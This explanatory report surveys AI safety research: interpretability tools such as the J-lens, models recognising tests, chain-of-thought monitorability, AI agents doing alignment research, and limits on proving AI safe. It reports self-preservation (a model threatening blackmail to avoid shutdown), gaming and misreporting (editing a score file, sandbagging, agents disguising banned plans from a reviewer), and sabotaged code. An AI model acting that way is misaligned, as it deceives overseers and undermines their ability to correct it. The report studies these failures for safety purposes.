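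The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" became active inside the model before it answered "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer changed to "6". They also replaced "France" with "China", and the same replacement correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that several parts of the model read the country from one shared place.

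Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are active in it at any moment, and it makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. To learn what the J-space does, the researchers removed its most active contents while the model worked. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its success on problems that need several steps dropped to nearly zero, and it became worse at summarising than a much smaller model.

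Complicated plans are easier to catch because much of a model's step-by-step reasoning passes through the J-space, which is small and partly readable. Habits are harder to catch. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in perfect Spanish. Similarly, if the bill-paying assistant had a habit of paying any invoice with a familiar logo, it could pay a forgery without the word "forgery" ever becoming active.

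The paper also describes a way to use this understanding to correct a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, but not on how it behaved in the task itself. Afterwards it behaved dishonestly less often in their tests, and internal patterns for words such as "honest" became active while it worked. When the researchers suppressed these new patterns, most of the improvement disappeared, which is evidence that the training had worked by changing the model's internal reasoning.

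### How far to trust the lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, and their reviews appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He found the same basic results, so they are not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's researchers.

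Nanda also considered whether the replacement experiments had a simpler explanation. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a vague sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and reach Paris in one step. In the second case, replacing "France" would work only because it resembles replacing "Paris", and the two replacements should be about equally effective. In the relevant layers of Claude, replacing "France" worked much better, which supports the two-step explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda checked, both replacements worked about equally well.

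He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing models, mainly for suggesting possibilities that auditors had not considered. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, though he says basically no existing interpretability technique avoids these problems. The lens shows which concepts are active but not how the model arrived at them.

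Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the results are mostly unreadable. The basic method also finds only concepts that match a single token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, although they describe extensions for longer phrases. This restriction would matter more for a superintelligence. If Olah is right that models beyond human level use concepts alien to people, a lens that translates everything into human words would miss those concepts or give them misleading names.

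Anthropic has used the lens on behaviour from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false numbers, the word "manipulation" became active in its J-space. Anthropic also examined a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of its answers.

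These examples show that the lens can reveal dishonesty, but they don't show how often it would. In the first, anyone who compared the file with the real results could have caught the model. In the second, the researchers already knew the model was a saboteur. To estimate the lens's reliability, researchers would have to apply it to many models, some honest and some not, without knowing which were which.

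### Can interpretability find most problems by 2027?

In April 2025, Amodei announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was more ambitious than his forecast of five to ten years. A method that detects nine out of ten serious problems would meet the goal but could still miss one that causes a catastrophe.

Nanda replied soon afterwards that interpretability was unlikely to become a highly reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He had once thought it was the only realistic way to achieve that reliability. The argument for that view is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal reasoning seems much harder. Nanda agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thought interpretability's flaws looked just as hard to fix, so people who criticised the tests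 for this were holding interpretability to a lower standard.

One of these flaws is that researchers would have to prove a negative. Finding a circuit for deception would teach them something important, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it. Nanda asked how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule deception out, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. A model may also rely on a very long list of minor rules, each harmless on its own, that combine in ways nobody foresees. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations only approximately, so something important could be in the part they leave out.

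A simpler method is to train a detector, called a probe, to recognise activations that accompany deception. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could detect deception with more than 99% confidence in new kinds of situations on new generations of models. Even a probe that caught 99% of deceptive actions and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones would raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If an assistant took a million actions, 100 of them deceptive, the probe would catch 99 deceptions and raise 9,999 false alarms. Somebody would have to check every alarm, and only about one in a hundred would be real.

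Some researchers who read his argument thought he was asking for too much. One suggested that people need only know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. If it is falling, each generation can help make its successor more honest. This would be much easier than finding every deceptive circuit, but it requires a measure of deception that still works as models change. If models become better at hiding deception, the measured level could fall while the real level rises.

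Nanda still thought interpretability was worth pursuing. An imperfect check can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of other checks. If behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and an internal check independently misses half, together they miss one in twenty. He also expected the first very powerful systems to be easier to check than a superintelligence, which might work out how to evade any safeguard people could design. The main exception he allowed was that large numbers of AIs doing research might discover something people had not.

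Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since adopted more modest aims. In 2025 it gave less priority to sparse autoencoders after simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Later that year it announced that it would no longer aim for a near-complete explanation of how models work, and would choose methods by how much they help with concrete safety problems. In 2026 Nanda said he would like to use the J-lens to audit Google's Gemini models, but would not be surprised if it didn't help in a particular investigation.

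By then Anthropic had made real progress towards its goal, though its own description of the lens suggests that it still had a long way to go. In July 2026 it called the lens "undoubtedly an imperfect method" and said it didn't know what determines which concepts enter the J-space. The evidence so far favours Nanda on reliability, but it also supports Amodei's more general prediction that researchers would learn to see much more of what happens inside a model.

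### When models recognise the test

Interpretability has improved, but tests of behaviour have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models have deliberately done worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could therefore release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous capability.

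Evaluation awareness is a problem because testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks its actions have real effects. It is not itself a sign of bad intentions, since a well-behaved model may recognise an artificial test because the test is unrealistic.

In an experiment with the J-lens, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that discovers an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail the executive. Sonnet 4.5 never did in the original runs, but the words "fake" and "fictional" were active in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs.

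The result suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. However, suppressing a pattern can have side effects, and Nanda warns that errors in the lens matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it. So some of the blackmail may have come from the intervention itself, and we can't infer from the experiment how often an unaltered model would blackmail someone in real life.

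In the tests that Rodriguez described, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half as tests. This matters because recognition can make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of them, half the true rate. If it recognises 99%, they will see it in 0.02%, a hundredth of the true rate. Testers can correct for this only if they know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

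Even without evaluation awareness, test scores can be a poor guide to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models still scored about as well as the originals on standard tests.

### When the written reasoning reveals less

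Many developers find it easiest to see why a model did something by reading its chain of thought, which is in ordinary language. Another AI can check far more of it than people could. Bengio and colleagues call reading it an effective but sometimes unreliable way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning. Nanda considered it a more promising safeguard for early powerful systems than interpretability. He argued that a model probably has to write down its intermediate steps to get the right answer on tasks at the limit of its ability.

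That advantage may shrink as models improve. Nanda notes that leading models can already do arithmetic with two or three steps without writing anything down. A model that can do more steps silently needs to write fewer of them, so a plan that once took a page of visible reasoning might eventually require none. Some researchers also expect future systems to reason mainly in numbers that people cannot read. Interpretability might recover some of that reasoning, but it would take more work than the current method, which requires little more than reading.

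A model's explanation can also be wrong even if the model has no reason to deceive anyone. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the J-lens research, mention earlier work by the J-lens group on how a model adds numbers. The model's description of its method had little to do with how it found the answer. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to people, who often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

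Developers can make the problem worse if they penalise a model for writing suspicious thoughts. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving but write harmless-looking thoughts. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. To keep the chain of thought useful, developers therefore have to avoid penalising what the model writes there.

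In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than those of its predecessors, meaning that a reader is less likely to detect misbehaviour from it. This is evidence against the hope that more capable systems will be easier to understand. The decline could be a temporary result of how OpenAI trained this one model, and other developers' models may differ. But Astra is one of the most capable systems in the world, and detecting misbehaviour matters most in such systems.

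### Has understanding kept up with capability?

Understanding of AI models has grown quickly relative to where it started. Amodei wrote in 2025 that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts. By mid-2026, researchers could read some of the reasoning a model doesn't write out and change the model's conclusions in predictable ways.

Capability has probably grown faster than understanding. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew in a year from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. Nothing suggests that the share of a leading model's behaviour that researchers can explain has tripled in any year. The best explanations tend to cover older or smaller models. Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, and Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated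 the J-lens largely on Sonnet 4.5, although Opus 4.6 had been out for five months. The two easiest ways to check a model, reading its chain of thought and observing its behaviour in tests, have also become less reliable for some of the newest systems.

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them whether users of a typical advanced system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, meaning a correct explanation of how it made them. Only about 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not. The survey predates circuit tracing and the J-lens, so it is evidence of how hard understanding AI systems looked before those methods, but it doesn't measure how much they have helped.

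Understanding and capability can be compared only roughly, because there is no agreed unit for understanding. The figure of 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet depends partly on the size the researchers chose for their sparse autoencoder. The "quarter of prompts" depends on which prompts researchers tried and what they found satisfying. The audit result comes from four teams and one planted objective. These numbers can't be combined or tracked across generations of models.

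A better measure of understanding would test how well researchers can predict a model's behavior. Before each release, one team could study the new model's internals and predict which of 1,000 unfamiliar forged invoices it would pay. A second team could make the same predictions from ordinary test results alone. The difference between their scores would show how much studying the internals had helped, and repeating the exercise for each release would show whether understanding was keeping pace with new models.

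## Can AI systems do the safety research?

Safety research is short of people. Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and much of the work may have to be repeated for a new model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Frontier models already help build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether they could help safety researchers in the same way.

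Much of the hope for a safe superintelligence depends on AI systems being able to do safety research. Suppose AI shortens the time between model generations from a year to four months. Safety researchers working at their old speed would get a third as much done per generation. If AI also tripled their speed, they would get as much done per generation as before.

### Each generation helps with the next

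*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan. A developer starts with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. It confirms that they are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people make the next generation safe and gather evidence that it isn't scheming either. If the evidence is good enough, the developer puts the new agents to work on the generation after that. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents are better than humans at all of it.

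The plan needs a starting generation that is good at research but can't do serious damage if its aims are wrong. The range of abilities that meets both conditions may be narrow, because an AI that understands training and testing well enough to improve them also knows a lot about how to get around them. Mistakes can also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation's safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The true figure could be higher if later generations catch earlier mistakes, or lower if one bad generation misleads people about all those that follow.

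In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes using AI for experimental safety research early on. The agents would do a huge amount of work testing and improving people's methods for judging research, including methods for judging the finished work and methods for judging whether the process that produced it can be trusted. Better methods would then help people automate more of the research.

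### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley published a test of how well AI can do part of safety research (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open-weight models to remove one fault at a time, from a set of ten that other researchers had already studied widely.

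| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
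| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the score where the other agents could see it. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

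Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 90% after, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent can't score well by fixing only one version of the problem. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

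For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so their success depended on people having already built several good benchmarks for the same failure.

### Why the human comparison is not a fair contest

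Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150.

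Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could see how their ideas scored and improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage is luck. If 150 methods were all equally good and chance moved their scores by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 13 points above the method's true value on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. A researcher allowed a second try might have fixed that. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

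In a second experiment, the researchers gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so current agents may not need an experienced person to tell them where to begin on faults that already have good benchmarks.

The part of the study closest to the full plan used a weaker model to improve a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated alignment test. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%. This result does not show that 60 hours of AI work could replace most of Anthropic's alignment training, because the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment and the test covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on.

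### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent got six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing them for the conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

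The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

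Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases don't explain why the agents ignored explicit limits on the paper's length. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ largely because of the tasks. Chen's agents got a score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to judge for themselves whether a result was worth having and when to start again, which they did badly. Safety research includes both kinds of work. Making a model less sycophantic is like Chen's task, and working out what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe is like Kirgis's.

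This weakness may not last. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could pass nearly all of it. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study, but most systems once couldn't do that either.

### How much of the research AI does now

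In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

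AI research agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in over half of them. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by a measure Anthropic published, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

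Anthropic drew these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models rated the work. Ratings that are too generous could still show a real rise if they were equally generous in February and August, but outsiders can't check that. Anthropic could survey its staff instead, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers that way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

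Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The work left to humans soon limits the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the company became limited by how quickly people could review it.

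### The checking problem

AI can produce safety research faster than people can, but people then have to determine whether it is right. If the developer of the bill-paying assistant asks agents to make it pay fewer forged invoices, the developer can check their work by sending the assistant new forgeries and counting how many it pays. The developer has no similar test when asking whether the assistant has a dangerous fault that nobody has thought of. The agents may return a long report that finds no such fault, but they may have missed one, as in an audit for hidden aims.

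Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". It has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. They argue that agents could therefore produce a convincing but wrong safety case even if none of them is scheming, and that this could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's reports typically contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 90. Training against the reviewers' complaints may remove those 90 and leave the other ten, and the reports will then look flawless to the same reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word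 "scheming" in the name of a test file, and the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from it.

Combining the results of many studies is also difficult, because the studies may share the same error. Suppose ten studies each find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption and mislead only if it is false, the chance is 20%. Shared errors are more likely when AI systems do the research, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model. A developer that treated their studies as independent could be far too confident that the new model was safe.

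In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think safety research can't rely on this, because the event that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous AI. If Shah is right that failures will appear first in weaker systems, developers will find and correct some of their errors, as scientists in other fields do.

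### Who checks the AI researchers?

One proposal is to have AIs check one another. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue about whether a piece of research is correct until they have narrowed their disagreement to one step, and a person judges that step. This suits a mathematical proof, which a single false step invalidates, better than it suits a safety case. Experts will disagree about some steps in a safety case, such as how much we can learn about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Debate also gives the judge no good way to weigh many pieces of evidence that may share an error.

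An AI that checks research may have the same blind spots as the AI that did it. In Chen's study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and also confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the detected cheating affected the methods Chen and colleagues reported. They add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many cases were missed.

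Another proposal is to train and test agents on problems whose answers people already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished studies too recent for the agent to have learned about. Kirgis's test worked in much the same way, since the graders had already spent months on the questions. Such tests are a good way to expose agents that do poor research. They are less useful for showing that an agent's skill will carry over to unsolved problems, because people could confirm that only if they were able to judge its answers to those problems.

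That leaves human review, which is slow. Chen's agents wrote 1,601 short papers. At an hour per paper, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows the scale at a large company. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. This system looks for misbehaviour rather than bad research, but people reviewing research would be similarly short of time. They could read a sample, chosen at random or by another AI, and would have to trust the rest. If a superintelligence wrote the papers, they might not be able to follow the argument even in the ones they read.

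These objections apply most strongly to the final judgement that a system is safe, and less to building tests, running experiments and fixing known faults, where people can check much of the work. If companies are going to build more capable systems anyway, flawed safety research by AI may be better than too little research by humans. But it is worse than no research if it persuades a developer to release a system the developer would otherwise have held back.

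### The same agents can work on capability

An AI that can do safety research can usually do capability research too. OpenAI gives this overlap as a reason for hope, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But it writes that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect capability research to gain more. Its results are generally easy to measure, so agents can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again, as Chen's agents did. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that, although their agents could test an idea in half an hour, some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

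AI could speed up capability research much more than safety research. Suppose it makes capability research five times as fast, but half of safety research is judgement that AI can't speed up. Even if the other half also becomes five times as fast, safety research as a whole would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5)). To keep the original balance between the two, a developer would have to put about three times as much effort into safety, assuming that progress rises in proportion to effort.

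It is hard to tell how the balance is shifting in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and proposes measures that would. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Safety therefore received a larger share in AI-driven work than in the rest. But this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

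A developer could change this balance quickly, because it can give its agents new instructions in a day, whereas retraining thousands of engineers as safety researchers would take years. It could wait until its agents were good enough at safety research, then postpone its next model and assign most of the agents to making that model safe. During the delay, it would lose ground to any rival that kept its agents working on capability.

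## Can any AI be made perfectly safe?

More safety research can lower the chance that an AI causes serious harm. Some computer scientists argue that nobody could ever show that the chance is zero, because any procedure for predicting a program's behaviour has limits.

### Why no checker can judge every program

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a particular property, such as sometimes paying a forged invoice. This holds for any property of behavior that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "invoice", which a simple search can check.

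Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No checker can always get this right. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong about it.

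Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first in isolation and then harms people if the first ever stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so a procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain it.

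Even a simple program can be hard to certify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Mathematicians think no such number exists, but they have been trying to prove it since the eighteenth century. Certifying that the program never opens the safe would require that proof. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, and neither would running it for a billion if the first exception came later.

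Pérez-Acle also proves that danger is easier to confirm than safety. If a program is going to open the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no method can identify every program that never will. Leaks of secret information are harder to confirm. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it knows. If one report stops short, an observer can't tell whether it has ended or is only slow, so some leaks are impossible to confirm.

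In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues more broadly that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. This is plausible for a decision that depends on billions of weights, since a full account may be too long for anyone to follow and a short one leaves things out. He later extended the argument to control. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt summarises his argument as being that people can't fully understand or predict even today's AI, so they have no hope of controlling something far smarter.

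### One program built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer about every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints the date and stops will never pay a forged invoice, and this is easy to prove. A checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe will never approve a dangerous program. It will also reject some safe ones, but a household that wants its bills paid needs only one program that passes.

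Alfonseca and colleagues' paper attracted wide press coverage after a journal published it in 2021. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk points out that the paper's argument leaves room for practical work on making future systems safe.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a system that people can check. The developer starts with small parts already proved safe and combines them only in ways that preserve safety, so the finished system is also safe. For an existing model, the developer can add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output, and replace every rejected output with a harmless default. The system then never produces anything the judge rejects, but somebody still has to write a judge that correctly identifies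 harmful outputs, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

This guarantee can fail when a model works in a loop, as an agent does. If the judge checks each payment separately, the bill-paying assistant could make a hundred acceptable payments that together empty the account. An agent may also never stop, so a judge that waits for the final result would have nothing to check. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps. If the steps and the size of the inputs are limited, people could in principle check every possible case, so Rice's theorem would no longer be an obstacle.

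In practice there are far too many cases to check one by one. An input of 300 bits, enough for fewer than 40 letters, has 2^300 possible values, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit doesn't remove the difficulty, because any checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for about as long as the limit allows. A useful proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once, which is much easier if the developer designed the system with the proof in mind.

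A proof about a system may also stop applying when the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people might certify a fixed system at one moment, but he uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can tell whether a certified system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve this, because any AI able to audit the first would be just as hard to certify.

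His result, like Rice's, is about every possible case. A developer could accept only changes that come with a new proof. The system would then stay within what people can prove, but it would miss some safe improvements.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence restricted enough to be proven safe would be very useful. They note that formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software is correct, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change would take the state of the world as its input, and they think the restrictions would make it useless for such work. This is their judgement, and the theorem doesn't settle how much a provably safe system could do.

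How often the hard cases arise also matters. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that most programs that defeat a checker are ones somebody designed to defeat it. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a superintelligence with unintended aims, which might write such a program.

### What a guarantee would require

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The guarantee relies on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

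For the bill-paying assistant, the world model would cover how the bank handles instructions and how the owner might respond to messages. The specification might be that no money goes to anyone the owner didn't mean to pay. The verifier could check the assistant as a whole or each payment before it goes out.

An advantage of checking each action is that the AI can remain opaque. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that the AI supply a proof that its action is safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The paper mentions a proof checker of only 300 lines of code, which people can inspect thoroughly. Even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of something false. If this works, people would have to understand the checker and the specification but not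 the AI, which would answer part of Yampolskiy's objection.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and say that only proof can guarantee control. They want computer chips, DNA synthesisers and other sensitive machines to run only instructions that come with a proof. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. They admit that an AI may need to be about as intelligent as a human before it can turn everything it has learned into code, so this approach could become available too late.

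**Modelling the world.** A proof is only as good as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, an AI with a perfect proof will meet its specification over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, this is about 90% over 100,000 steps but 37% over a million. An assistant that takes a thousand steps a day would reach a million in under three years. The proof doesn't show it, but the true probability could be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

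People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would be a human-level AI. They suggest using a model that includes everything a person might do, without estimating which actions are most likely, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. This caution can rule out too much. If an owner might approve any payee after reading a persuasive message, the verifier must block every message from the assistant about new payees.

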